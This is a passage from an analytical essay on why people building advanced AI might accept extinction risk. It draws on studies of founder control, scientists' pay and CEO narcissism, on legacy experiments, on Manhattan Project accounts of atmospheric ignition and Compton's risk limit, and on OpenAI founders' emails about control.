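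The link between giving up control and having a more valuable company is better established than the explanation for it. Only 10 to 20 percent of the companies Wasserman invited answered each year's survey. Giving up control may bring in investors and managers who make a company more valuable, but an already successful company also attracts investors who can insist on board seats. Wasserman did not assume in the tests that causation runs only one way. Some founders may keep control only because nobody offered to invest.

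These founders also may not have given up any money of their own. Wasserman measured the value of the company, not of the founder's shares. If control lowers the company's value by 15 percent, a founder who keeps control and 23.5 percent of the shares is as rich as one who gives up control and keeps 20 percent. In his data, companies with a founder as chief executive were no more likely than others to have founders who owned most of the shares, so control does not always bring a bigger stake. But a few extra percentage points of ownership would be enough to cancel the loss. Cirne's choices at New Relic are better evidence of a control motive than the averages, because he had lost control once and knew what he would have to give up to keep it.

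A strong wish for control need not make a founder reckless. Wasserman suggests that refusing outside investors may lower a company's risk, since investors often press for faster growth, which makes complete failure more likely. The founder of an AI company might similarly want control to resist investors who would rush a release. But a founder who controls the board can also ignore directors who urge caution. The average effect of founder control on company value does not show which kind of founder runs a particular company.

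### Scientists who accept less pay

The equivalent question for scientists is whether they will take a lower salary to do research on their own terms. Comparing scientists' salaries cannot answer it, because the most able scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. In a study published in 2004, the economist Scott Stern avoided this problem by comparing different job offers made to the same person. Williams (2015) explains the study for MIT economics students in *Scientific workforce*.

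Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing their first research post after the doctorate. Sixty-six had received more than one job offer, 164 offers in all. For each offer, he recorded the salary, whether the employer allowed scientists to publish, how strongly it encouraged them to, and whether the new hire could continue existing projects. The employers most open to science appeared to pay less when he compared offers made to the same person, but not when he compared offers across different people. The result held when he left out universities.

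A scientist can value the freedom more than the size of such a pay cut suggests. Contact with other researchers may also make the scientist more useful to the company, which then passes on part of the gain in higher pay. In Williams's version of the model, an open policy changes the salary by the scientist's share of that gain minus the amount the scientist would give up to work under it. Suppose publishing makes a biologist worth $10,000 a year more to her employer, she gets half of this, and she would give up $15,000 to be able to publish. A company that lets her publish will pay her $10,000 less than one that doesn't, although publishing is worth $15,000 to her.

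Stern's sample is small and covers one profession at one stage of a career. His method also assumes that all the offers were equally serious and that the jobs did not differ in other ways that affect pay. Williams suggests that young scientists may value publication because it helps their careers. A biologist who gives up $10,000 now for papers that will bring a better-paid job in five years is making an investment, and may have no special love of discovery.

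Later work suggests that scientists differ widely in how much they value publishing. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in industrial research jobs that differed only in the opportunity to publish. Many cared little about publishing, and some saw it as a burden. Those who did care had various reasons, such as advancing science or improving their job prospects, and these reasons affected how much extra pay they wanted for giving it up. Abler scientists wanted more because they cared more about publishing. Sauermann and Roach's survey of over 1,900 science and engineering doctoral candidates, *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014), again found that willingness to give up publishing varied. The salaries in the survey of life scientists were hypothetical, and people may give more weight to their ideals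 in a hypothetical choice than when considering a real offer.

The finding about ability is the most relevant to AI, since leading researchers come from the top of their field. But people who choose to work in companies are not typical scientists. In *A taste for science?*, Roach and Sauermann (2010) found that doctoral students who preferred industry had a weaker taste for science than those who preferred universities, and cared more about salary and access to resources. For AI researchers, the main resource is computing power. Access to it may be a non-monetary reward, because some systems are too expensive to build outside companies.

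All these studies use publishing as a stand-in for the attractions of science, but it represents the creation motive poorly. A published paper gives its author credit, which has more to do with fame than with the appeal of making a new kind of mind. Williams also describes a model by the economists Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein that comes closer to the creation motive. In this model, scientists want to choose their own line of research, and companies must pay them extra to give up that choice. However, the model starts from Stern's result and includes no new measurement of what scientists want.

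### AI researchers

*Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016) reports interviews with researchers in the field from which today's AI companies recruited, including some who had moved into industry. All the interviewees in industry still cared about publishing in academic venues, though some, especially at startups, accepted that they could not always make it a priority. One worked for a company that paid researchers a bonus for publishing, so papers, the usual sign of a love of science, also brought them money. The interviews took place before ChatGPT, when a machine-learning researcher could take a job in industry without expecting to work on a technology that might cause human extinction.

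More recently, *Pay and Beyond* (2025) finds that advertisements for AI jobs are more likely than comparable ones to mention non-monetary benefits, particularly parental leave, an inclusive culture and remote work. At the largest American companies, those in the S&P 500, AI jobs stand out only for the language about culture. Before generative AI, smaller companies often offered benefits partly in place of higher pay, while high pay and good benefits tended to go together at the largest ones. Advertisements show what employers think will attract people, and they cover far more ordinary jobs than the few at the top of an AI laboratory. They also mention rewards such as parental leave, which are non-monetary but not the kind people worry would lead someone to gamble with human survival.

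A survey that tested the whole theory would have to give AI researchers choices like Mara's, such as how much salary they would give up to have their name on the first AGI, to have a vote on its values, or to finish the design themselves. They would also have to state the highest chance of human extinction at which they would continue, and whether they would accept less risk if somebody else got the credit. Asking only how likely they think extinction is wouldn't show how much risk they would tolerate. The answers would need to be anonymous, since few employees would openly admit that they would risk everyone's life for a place in history.

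### Narcissistic chief executives

Research on narcissism deals more directly with boldness. Chatterjee and Hambrick (2007), in *It's All about Me*, studied 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2004. By narcissists they meant people with very inflated views of themselves who constantly need others to confirm those views. They did not give the executives a personality test. They used four outward signs:

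- how prominently the chief executive's photograph appeared in the annual report
- how prominently press releases featured the chief executive
- how often the chief executive used words such as "I" and "me" in interviews
- how much more the chief executive earned than the company's second-best-paid executive

Companies whose chief executives scored high changed strategy more often, made more and larger acquisitions, and had results that swung further in both directions. *It's all about me* concludes that such executives favour bold actions that attract attention and lead to big wins or big losses, but that their companies generally perform no better or worse on average than others. This is roughly what one would expect from somebody who enjoys the drama for its own sake.

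Each of the four signs can have another cause. A communications department may choose the photograph, and an interviewer who asks about an executive's childhood will hear "I" more often than one who asks about sales. A board may pay its chief executive far more than anyone else because a rival is trying to hire them. A founder who runs everything could score high on all four without being unusually vain. Combining the signs reduces the effect of accidents in any one of them, but does not help if all four reflect power inside the company. Powerful executives can also push through acquisitions that weaker ones cannot, so power might explain the bold strategies. According to *New study measures narcissistic CEOs' effect on corporate strategy, performance* (2007), the researchers compared the scores with what the companies did afterwards. This makes it less likely that a dramatic takeover produced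 the publicity that counted as narcissism, but does not separate narcissism from power.

Some follow-up research has the same difficulty. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes a study of 300 large American companies from 1997 to 2006 that also measured narcissism by indirect signs. It found that narcissistic chief executives tended to copy strategies from companies where they had worked before, and were less influenced by what other board members had seen elsewhere. The study extends the original result to other industries and another kind of decision, but it does not independently check whether the signs measure narcissism. Researchers were still working on that problem in 2024, when Junge et al. took up the measurement of executive narcissism again in *Narcissism at the CEO–TMT Interface*.

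Narcissism is also different from the legacy motive. Chatterjee and Hambrick (2011), in *Executive Personality, Capability Cues, and Risk Taking*, proposed that highly narcissistic chief executives pay little attention to objective measures of their performance but become much bolder after public praise. In that account the reward is the admiration of living people, whereas somebody who wants posterity's approval might care little for applause now. The risks are also different, because even the boldest takeover mostly endangers shareholders' money and employees' jobs, and those people would survive the loss. The study is therefore evidence that some executives who seek attention take larger business risks, but not evidence of how they would act if the possible loss were human extinction.

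### Reminders of death and gifts to the future

The experiments on legacy itself, by contrast, point towards more concern for people who will live later. Many draw on terror management theory, a psychological account of how people cope with knowing they will die. Wade-Benzoni (2006), in *Legacies, Immortality, and the Future*, argued that helping future generations satisfies a wish for immortality, because the help continues to have effects after the helper dies. She predicted that people who had just thought about death would be more generous to future generations than to needy people alive today.

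People usually allocate less to others in the future than to others in the present. In *It's Only a Matter of Time*, Wade-Benzoni, Tost and colleagues (2012) found in experiments that this tendency no longer held when participants had first been prompted to think about death. They propose that thinking about death makes people want to have a lasting effect on others.

This is weak evidence for conclusions about AI builders. Some later experiments have failed to reproduce other effects that psychologists attributed to reminders of death. In *Registered Replication Report*, Rife et al. (2025) had 22 laboratories repeat a different terror-management experiment on 3,447 people, and noted considerable ambiguity about how large such effects are. These results don't refute the finding about generosity, which concerned a different outcome, but they are a reason to replicate it before relying on it.

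Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015), in *How Will I Be Remembered?*, asked people about legacy directly, without bringing up death. In a pilot study, 245 Americans recruited online answered questions about how much they cared about their legacy, then decided how much of a possible $10 lottery bonus they would give to a tree-planting charity. The quarter who cared most about their legacy gave $3.41 on average, and the quarter who cared least gave $1.75. This difference could have arisen because generous people also like to describe themselves as wanting a good legacy.

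The main experiment dealt with that problem by randomly assigning 312 new participants to two groups. One group spent about six and a half minutes writing a short essay on what they wanted future generations to remember them for, while the other group did not write an essay. The writers then pledged an average of $3.34 of the possible bonus, compared with $2.31 in the other group, and reported stronger intentions to act on climate change. The effect on giving was small to medium by the usual statistical standards.

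The wish to be remembered may not be why the essay increased giving. The instructions told people to think of ways they would have a positive impact, such as teaching skills to others, so some may have given more because they had just been thinking about helping. A control group that wrote about helping strangers anonymously would have separated these explanations, but the actual control group wrote nothing. Zaval and colleagues found that the writers scored higher on a short questionnaire about legacy eight minutes later, 4.47 against 4.19 on a six-point scale. But they found only weak evidence that this increase accounted for the larger gifts.

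A more basic difference between these participants and an AI builder is that nobody in the experiment could become famous by doing something dangerous. Participants could leave a better legacy only by giving more money, so the wish to be remembered and concern for future people were both reasons to give more. In terms of Mara's decision, the experiment could show that thinking about legacy raises S, the value she places on survival, but it gave participants no chance to pursue R, the reward for building.

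Those two effects could cancel out. Suppose that reflecting on her legacy makes Mara value humanity's survival 45 percent more, roughly the proportion by which donations rose. This is only an illustration, since a donation of a few dollars does not measure how much anyone values human survival. If she thinks the world is safe without her and the fame is still worth 50, the highest risk she would accept falls from 33.3 to 25.6 percent. But if the same reflection also makes fame 45 percent more attractive, her limit returns to 33.3 percent. An experiment that offers only safe ways to be remembered cannot distinguish these cases.

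Hurlstone, Price and colleagues came somewhat closer to studying a decision about catastrophe in *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game*. Players could make sacrifices to prevent dangerous climate change, and messages that appealed to the wish for a positive legacy made them less inclined to neglect later generations. Here too, though, the danger came from players' reluctance to make these sacrifices, and nobody could earn lasting recognition by causing it. A closer imitation of the AI race would offer lasting public credit to the first team to finish a project, let teams move faster by skipping safety checks, and make everyone lose if the winner's project failed. If writing about their legacy beforehand led players to skip more checks, that would suggest the wish to be remembered is dangerous, while fewer skipped checks would be much stronger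 evidence that the legacy motive makes people careful.

The game would still be played for small stakes. An online participant decides only whether to give away a few dollars, while a founder has spent years choosing this work and has colleagues, investors and competitors who affect every decision. Founders may also have wanted a place in history long before they started a company, so they would learn little from a six-minute essay. The experiments refute the idea that a wish to be remembered always works against future people, but they give no reason to expect that it will restrain someone who can satisfy it by building AGI first.

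In follow-up experiments, Zaval and colleagues found signs that thinking about legacy changes behaviour only when people feel they have some control over what happens. This matters in a race because a builder who accepts the "someone else will build it" argument feels little control over whether the world faces the danger. Concern for legacy might therefore do less to make that builder careful, yet the builder might still feel able to decide whether history remembers them or a rival.

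## What the atomic bomb's builders said about why they continued

The builders of the first atomic bomb faced stakes that no experiment can reproduce. They worked for the Manhattan Project, an American-led wartime programme. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed its main design laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Some of the builders feared for a time that the bomb might destroy all life on earth, and several later explained why they and their colleagues had carried on. AI builders have compared their own work to the project. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in 2015, and Hinton's remark that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet" echoes a phrase of Oppenheimer's.

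### Oppenheimer and the hydrogen bomb

Oppenheimer used the phrase in April 1954, at a hearing on whether to let him keep his access to nuclear secrets. One complaint against him was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, a much more powerful weapon in which an atomic bomb sets off nuclear fusion. In October 1949, soon after the first Soviet atomic test, a government committee that he chaired had advised against an all-out effort to build one. In the part of his cross-examination printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he agreed that he had signed an annex saying that "a super bomb should never be produced", and that the annex opposed the whole programme, not just a rushed one.

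By early 1951 physicists had found a much better design for the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer told the hearing he could hardly imagine the committee's report having the same tone if its members had known this in 1949. When you see something "technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", he said, and you argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. He said it had been the same with the atomic bomb: "I do not think anybody opposed making it".

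Oppenheimer, himself a builder, described the creation motive and tied it to a dangerous decision. According to the annex, nobody should ever build the weapon, and a neater design does not address that objection. Yet Oppenheimer said the design would have changed the committee's advice.

It could, however, have done so because a weapon that was now practical for the United States was probably practical for the Soviet Union too. In terms of Mara's decision, the discovery increased both the satisfaction of making the thing and the danger she would face from others if she stayed out. Either change would make a builder more willing to go ahead. Oppenheimer was also defending his loyalty, and it helped him to present his earlier opposition as doubt about a clumsy design. But he had little reason to invent the unflattering admission that he and his colleagues had built first and discussed the consequences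 afterwards.

### Rotblat and the colleagues who stayed

At least one scientist at Los Alamos, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, came to think that the work should stop. He arrived with the British team early in 1944. He had started work on the bomb because he feared that Germany would build one, and he never meant the Allies to use theirs. *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes a 1985 essay in which Rotblat explained his decision. "I convinced myself", he wrote, that the Allies could stop Germany from using a bomb only by having their own and threatening to retaliate.

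In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who headed the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from the same essay, Rotblat calls this "a disagreeable shock", but he stayed for another nine months. An obituary article in The New York Review of Books, based partly on e-mails with him, says that he decided to leave after an American intelligence team found evidence in Strasbourg that Germany had no large bomb project. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

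Even Rotblat was slow to act on his own reasoning. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he says he realized as soon as he reached Los Alamos that his fear of a German bomb was groundless, because building one took enormous effort even for the United States. He kept working, unhappily, in case the Germans found a shortcut.

Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined mainly because of Germany, and in his essay he asks why they did not leave too. The reason they gave him most often was scientific curiosity. They wanted to find out whether their calculations and predictions were right, and felt they should join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Still others agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared taking a stand would damage their careers.

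All these people belonged to what Rotblat calls a minority with a social conscience. He says that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. So he does not claim that curiosity kept most of Los Alamos at work. His list also leaves out fame and power, although concern for a career is close to concern for status.

The curiosity he describes was partly a wish to see the result, similar to Musk's wish to be alive to see AGI. It gave people at the secret laboratory a reason to stay, because anyone who left would miss the test.

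These scientists put off weighing the danger until they had made the discovery, as Oppenheimer also described. They did not tell Rotblat that the discovery was worth the danger. The formula for Mara's risk limit cannot represent this delay, because it assumes that she compares risk and reward before she acts. Yet people at Los Alamos were already discussing the danger. The physicist Niels Bohr, who came to Rotblat's room in the mornings to hear the BBC news, sometimes stayed to talk about his fear of a nuclear arms race between East and West. Scientists who waited for the test before joining the debate had only three weeks until the United States bombed Hiroshima.

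Rotblat's account of his colleagues is secondhand and contains no numbers. He published it forty years later, after decades of campaigning against nuclear weapons. Security officials had forbidden him to discuss his reasons for leaving, so his list comes from conversations either before he announced his decision or long afterwards.

Records from the time may be no more reliable. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos insisted on secrecy, so Rotblat agreed to say he was leaving out of worry for his wife, who was still in Poland. A historian who had only that explanation would get his motive wrong. Rotblat does not present himself as better than those who stayed, and writes that he "cannot guarantee" he would act differently in a similar situation.

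### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

Bohr worried about an arms race after the war, but there was also a fear that the first explosion itself might cause a catastrophe. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, explained how this fear arose when Horgan interviewed him in 1991 (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). At a 1942 meeting of about eight physicists at Berkeley, Edward Teller asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air. Its heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the energy they released might make more nuclei fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Oppenheimer called this "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory. Bethe did the calculations and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". Emil Konopinski later made more thorough calculations at Los Alamos.

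The calculation compares how fast fusion adds energy to hot air with how fast radiation from the air's fast-moving electrons carries energy away. The burning can spread only if fusion adds energy faster than radiation removes it.

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a Los Alamos report of August 1946. They deliberately exaggerated the danger, for instance by assuming that nitrogen nuclei would fuse whenever they collided hard enough. Even so, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest, at about 1.6 to 1, when the air was hotter than a hundred billion degrees. To start a self-sustaining reaction, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to roughly that temperature, far beyond the capability of any weapon then planned. The report still ended by calling for more work, because the argument was complex and had too little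 experimental support.

That report came out a year after the first explosions, so it is imperfect evidence of how sure the scientists were at the Trinity test, when they set off the first bomb in the New Mexico desert in July 1945. Bethe told Horgan that he was completely certain. His only worry that morning was that the initiator, which he had helped design, would fail. Enrico Fermi, who had built the first nuclear reactor, took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, which Bethe remembered as a joke to relieve the tension. But James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, recalled that the flash was brighter and longer than he had expected, and that for an instant he thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

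Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, argues in *The Doomsday Machine* that nearly every account is wrong that the scientists had proved ignition impossible before the test. He says Fermi, for one, did not accept Bethe's assurance. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test, when the physicists were extrapolating further from known facts. This gives Ellsberg some support, but Teller was trying to persuade Fermi that the hydrogen bomb would be safe, so it suited him to place the uncertainty in the past.

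Bethe's public statements also grew more confident. Soon after the war, Time quoted him telling a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". By the 1970s he was saying there was "no chance whatever", and in 1991 he called the idea "absolute nonsense". Later physics supports the stronger wording. Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, describes new computer calculations at Livermore, the weapons laboratory he directed. They simulated an explosion of 375 megatons, thousands of times more powerful than the bombs of 1945, and assumed that nuclei would fuse much more readily than measurements suggested. The reactions in the air soon died out, after producing less than 2.5 percent as much energy as the explosion. The danger was therefore never real, though the scientists of 1945 had to rely on cruder calculations.

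### Compton's limit of three in a million

A popular story that Compton set a maximum acceptable risk goes back to a 1959 article in *The American Weekly* by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that, in Buck's account, Compton decided to proceed only if the chance of disaster was less than three in a million. Horgan, citing the same article, reports that Compton approved the test after calculating odds "slightly less" than one in three million. The limit in the first version is about nine times the estimate in the second.

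In his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), Compton gives no number. He writes that nobody should ever make the bombs unless the calculations firmly showed that they could not explode the air or the sea. In both the memoir and Buck's article, he says that accepting slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking the end of humanity.

Bethe rejected the number but gave different explanations for it. In the 1970s, after another physicist had revived the story, he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 1991 he said that Compton had never stopped worrying, because he had not seen Bethe's or Konopinski's calculations. If that is right, Compton could hardly have known that the odds were below his limit. Bethe's memory was also imperfect, and he wrongly dated Compton's interview to about 1947. But his doubts about the number are reasonable. Comparing energy gains with energy losses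 gives a safety margin, not a probability, and none of the accounts explains how that margin could have been converted into odds of three in a million. Compton may well have said something like this to Buck, but the evidence that he used such a limit during the war is weak.

A limit of three in a million would be more than 6,000 times lower than the 2 percent that Scott Aaronson has given as his own limit for AI. If Mara values survival at 100 and the world is safe without her system, she would have this limit only if she valued the reward for building at 0.0003. If Compton had this limit, he placed enormous weight on human survival, because his reward included helping to defeat Hitler. The standard in his memoir, a firm demonstration that disaster was impossible, is at least as strict.

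According to Nautilus, Compton and Oppenheimer kept working because they feared a German bomb, while others tried to quantify the risk that a bomb would ignite the air. Continuing the work was consistent with a strict limit on that risk, because a bomb could not ignite the air until someone detonated it.

Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on the open letter of July 2026 that the Manhattan Project's scientists thought they might ignite the atmosphere but went ahead with the test anyway. This makes them sound more reckless than the evidence suggests, because those who had studied the problem most closely thought the danger was negligible. Their decision is therefore little evidence of how much risk of extinction they would have accepted for the sake of discovery.

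The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that Max Tegmark, an AI safety campaigner, wants companies to be as cautious as the atomic bomb's physicists were in the 1940s and make similar calculations before they release all-powerful systems. He calculated a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. But the physicists could base their calculations on well-understood forces between nuclei, and nobody has an equally secure theory of how a superintelligent system would behave.

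The physicists also made their judgement in secret, on behalf of everyone else. In March 1946 Percy Bridgman, an eminent physicist but not a nuclear one, wrote to Bethe about a planned underwater test, which he feared might set off fusion in the sea. He wrote that, to an outsider, the case for running "even the slightest risk" of such a catastrophe looked exceedingly weak. Bridgman was wrong about the physics, but like Mara's bystander, he shared the danger without the reward.

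### War, patriotism and private companies

The war explains much of what the scientists did. Rotblat told the National Security Archive that news of Japan's cruelty to prisoners persuaded many of his colleagues that they might have to use the bomb, and he suspected that this was true even of Oppenheimer. Some of the project's leaders were also strongly patriotic. According to an article in CERN Courier, Compton's memoir shows clear sympathy for the nationalist aims of government officials, some of whom wanted the United States to have the advantage of being the only country with the bomb. A scientist who stayed could have been curious, patriotic and afraid for friends in the Pacific all at once, and no one can now say which motive was decisive.

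AI companies recruit in peacetime, and their employees can resign and say why, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic. Their decision to stay is therefore freer than it was for scientists at Los Alamos, although a large salary can also keep people from leaving. Founders differ even more from the bomb's scientists, because they chose to start their companies and have a large say in what those companies build and release. Oppenheimer ran a laboratory for a government that decided how to use the weapon, so his testimony is a better guide to the appeal of discovery than to the desire to control the future.

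Many of the scientists first justified the project by the threat from Germany, and when that threat disappeared they found other reasons to continue. This may be the closest parallel with AI builders. Rotblat was the only scientist who left, as far as the writer in The New York Review of Books knew. AI builders who say they must stay ahead of a more dangerous rival make a similar argument. If they carried on at the same pace after that rival fell far behind or agreed to stop, it would be fair to conclude that the rival had not been their only reason.

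## Private emails, diaries and notes from AI companies

The founders of OpenAI argued about one another's motives by email while they were still deciding what kind of organisation to build, whereas the atomic bomb's builders mostly explained themselves years after the war. Much of the OpenAI argument is now public because Musk sued. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) recounts that he filed the case in 2024 and accused Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and its backer Microsoft of betraying the organisation's nonprofit mission. Each side drew attention to the newly public papers that helped it. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* gathers the emails from the court file and from OpenAI's own posts.

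These emails were not meant for the public, but Altman was courting a billionaire donor, and Musk was later bargaining with colleagues whose skills he needed. Only Brockman, in his diary, was writing just for himself.

### Altman's first emails to Musk

On May 25, 2015, Altman told Musk he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator, the startup investor he then ran, begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, while the people who built it would be paid like the staff of a successful startup. Musk replied two hours later that this was "Probably worth a conversation". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces both messages from the court file.

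This is a clear example of the "someone else will build it" argument, and Altman wrote it in the same year that he publicly warned about superhuman AI. In terms of Mara's decision, he was saying that q, the risk if he stayed out, was already well above zero. He didn't estimate q or explain why his project would be safer than Google's. He promised to "aggressively support all regulation", but he didn't consider working for regulation instead of building AI.

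His next proposal, on June 24, was for a project that would try to build general AI before anyone else and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". He suggested five people to govern the technology: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, and the internet entrepreneurs Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Where it wasn't obvious how to use AI for the good of the world, "the 5 of us would decide". Musk answered, "Agree on all".

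Altman's own words show that he wanted a large say in how the world uses AGI, which is a control motive. It is a fairly mild one, since he wanted one vote in five and anyone planning how to govern AGI has to name somebody to do it. But neither man asked in this exchange what right five technology entrepreneurs had to decide for everyone else.

Altman had also been planning an open letter on regulation. He now suggested releasing it after the project was under way, with a message saying the work had made him think about what constraints the world needed. A letter from people doing the work might well have been taken more seriously. Still, he would be starting the project before calling for rules, much as Oppenheimer said physicists had argued about the bomb's use only after building it.

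Some of the people who joined OpenAI gave up a lot of money. In February 2016 Brockman told Musk that founding team members received $275,000 in salary and a small stake in Y Combinator's startups. At the exchange rate in his email, the package was worth about $535,000 a year. Facebook's AI laboratory had verbally offered one of them, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million. If that offer was firm, Zaremba gave up roughly $700,000 a year, far more than the biologists in Stern's study gave up to work in companies open to science. Brockman did not say what Zaremba wanted in return. Altman believed the staff were "all motivated by the mission here", but he wrote this while proposing to raise everyone's pay because DeepMind was about to make counteroffers.

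### Musk's fear of DeepMind

Musk's emails from OpenAI's first months are mostly about its rival DeepMind, which Google already owned. In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two months later, in answer to a newspaper's questions, he wrote that the wise course was to make sure AI's power was "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", and that he and the other founders had created OpenAI for this reason. He expressed the same fear in the private email as in the answer meant for publication, which is a reason to think it was sincere.

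In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the court file warned Musk that giving AI research away might "increase the risk to the world". Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, the leading scientist among them, replied that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, but that for now sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes".

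Here someone had told the founders that their policy was dangerous, and Sutskever defended it by pointing to a competitive advantage. He evidently thought the danger lay years ahead, when the policy would have changed, so this is not a good example of accepting danger for a reward.

### Bargaining over control in 2017

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders believed that building AGI would take billions of dollars in computing power, more than a nonprofit could easily raise. On July 12, Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a plan. He wrote that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment might use so much computing power that there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". He thought that with enough funding, OpenAI had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

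That phrase expresses a wish to shape the future, and perhaps also excitement about making a new kind of mind. Sutskever was asking for money, so he had reason to make the prize sound large. His plan listed what OpenAI needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI": the best results each year, more chips, more staff and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". None of the four was safety research, though his progress report in the same email mentioned work on defending AI systems against deliberately misleading inputs.

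The founders agreed to create a for-profit company, and then had to decide who would control it. On August 28, Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, sent Musk a summary of Brockman's and Sutskever's concerns. She reported that they had one non-negotiable demand, "an ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. They were willing to give Musk more control if he spent more time on the company. She thought they might let him have nearly full control for two or three years if he worked on it five to ten hours a week. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that she should encourage them to start their own company.

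The talks continued anyway. Brockman testified at the 2026 trial that he and Sutskever had proposed giving Musk a bare majority of the shares and taking 11 percent each, according to Local News Matters. A text message of September 4 described Musk as "fairly non-negotiable" about holding 50 to 60 percent. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) attributes the message to Zilis, but *OpenAI Email Archives* attributes it to Brockman. The difference matters because Zilis represented Musk, while Brockman was negotiating with him.

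Musk set out his terms for the board in an email on September 13. The investors in the first round, mostly himself, would appoint four directors, and the holders of ordinary shares, in practice Brockman, Sutskever and Altman, would elect three. Musk would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". As new investors and independent directors joined, the board would grow to 12 or perhaps 16, leaving him with a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. He wrote that "we should probably lose" if everyone else they had invited was against them.

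OpenAI's post reprints the whole email, but its summary quotes only the words about initial control and stops before "but this will change quickly". The omission makes Musk's terms look harsher than they were.

Even so, his own rules could have prevented the change. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two could block an appointment. Once Musk had filled his four seats on a board of seven, two of his appointees could have stopped it from growing and preserved his four-to-three majority. His opponents could have blocked new directors too, but that would also have left him with a majority. Musk thought none of this would matter, because in his experience boards of sensible people hardly ever had a serious dispute that one vote decided.

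### The "Honest Thoughts" email

A week later, on September 20, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts", which he and Brockman had signed. They told Musk that his proposal gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want to control the finished AGI, but they wrote that the way he negotiated showed absolute control was "extremely important" to him. For example, they said, he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job.

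They worried that Musk would keep control as AGI came closer, whatever he intended at the time. They also shared his fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind "could create an AGI dictatorship", and concluded that it would be a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator instead.

Altman's colleagues questioned him too. After almost two years of working with him, they still couldn't tell what he wanted. "We don't understand why the CEO title is so important to you", they wrote, adding that his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. But they also credited him with standing his ground on the long-term control of AGI when they had been ready to ignore it. Altman may have resisted Musk on principle, or he may have wanted the position for himself.

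Musk replied nine minutes after the email arrived. He wrote that he had had enough and that they could either "go do something on your own" or continue with the nonprofit. He would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" giving them free money to create a startup.

Altman's only reply in this thread was that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" He did not address the questions about his motives. OpenAI's post gives his message the same time as Musk's, 2:17 p.m., but the court copies at Internal Tech Emails date it to 9:17 the next morning, which would have given him a night to think about his answer. By September 22, Zilis was telling Musk that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever and wanted ten days away.

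The exchange documents a fight over control but doesn't settle why Musk wanted it. Someone who wanted above all to run AGI could have kept negotiating. Musk instead sent his partners back to a nonprofit in which he had no majority, though he was its main donor and could threaten to withdraw. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reports that in early October he asked for two more seats on the nonprofit's board, and that he later pressed for a merger with Tesla. On February 1, 2018, he told Sutskever and Brockman that Tesla was the only path that could "even hope to hold a candle to Google". Fear of Google alone might have led him to the same conclusion, but each of his solutions would have given him more control.

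### Mars and Musk's children

Two well-known claims about Musk's motives come from OpenAI's recollections of what he said, and none of the released emails confirms either. In its 2024 post, OpenAI wrote that Musk said on a call that he did not care about equity for himself and just needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. *The truth Elon left out* repeated this in January 2026. It added that Musk said he needed full control because he had been burned by not having it in the past, and that when the founders discussed succession, he surprised them "by talking about his children controlling AGI".

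Brockman's diary partly supports the Mars story. In November 2017, apparently summarising a conversation with Zilis, he wrote that Musk would not risk his own money and was "not going to give up on mars". Brockman did not mention $80 billion or the call, but the entry shows that someone involved was already attributing Musk's financial decisions to his plans for Mars.

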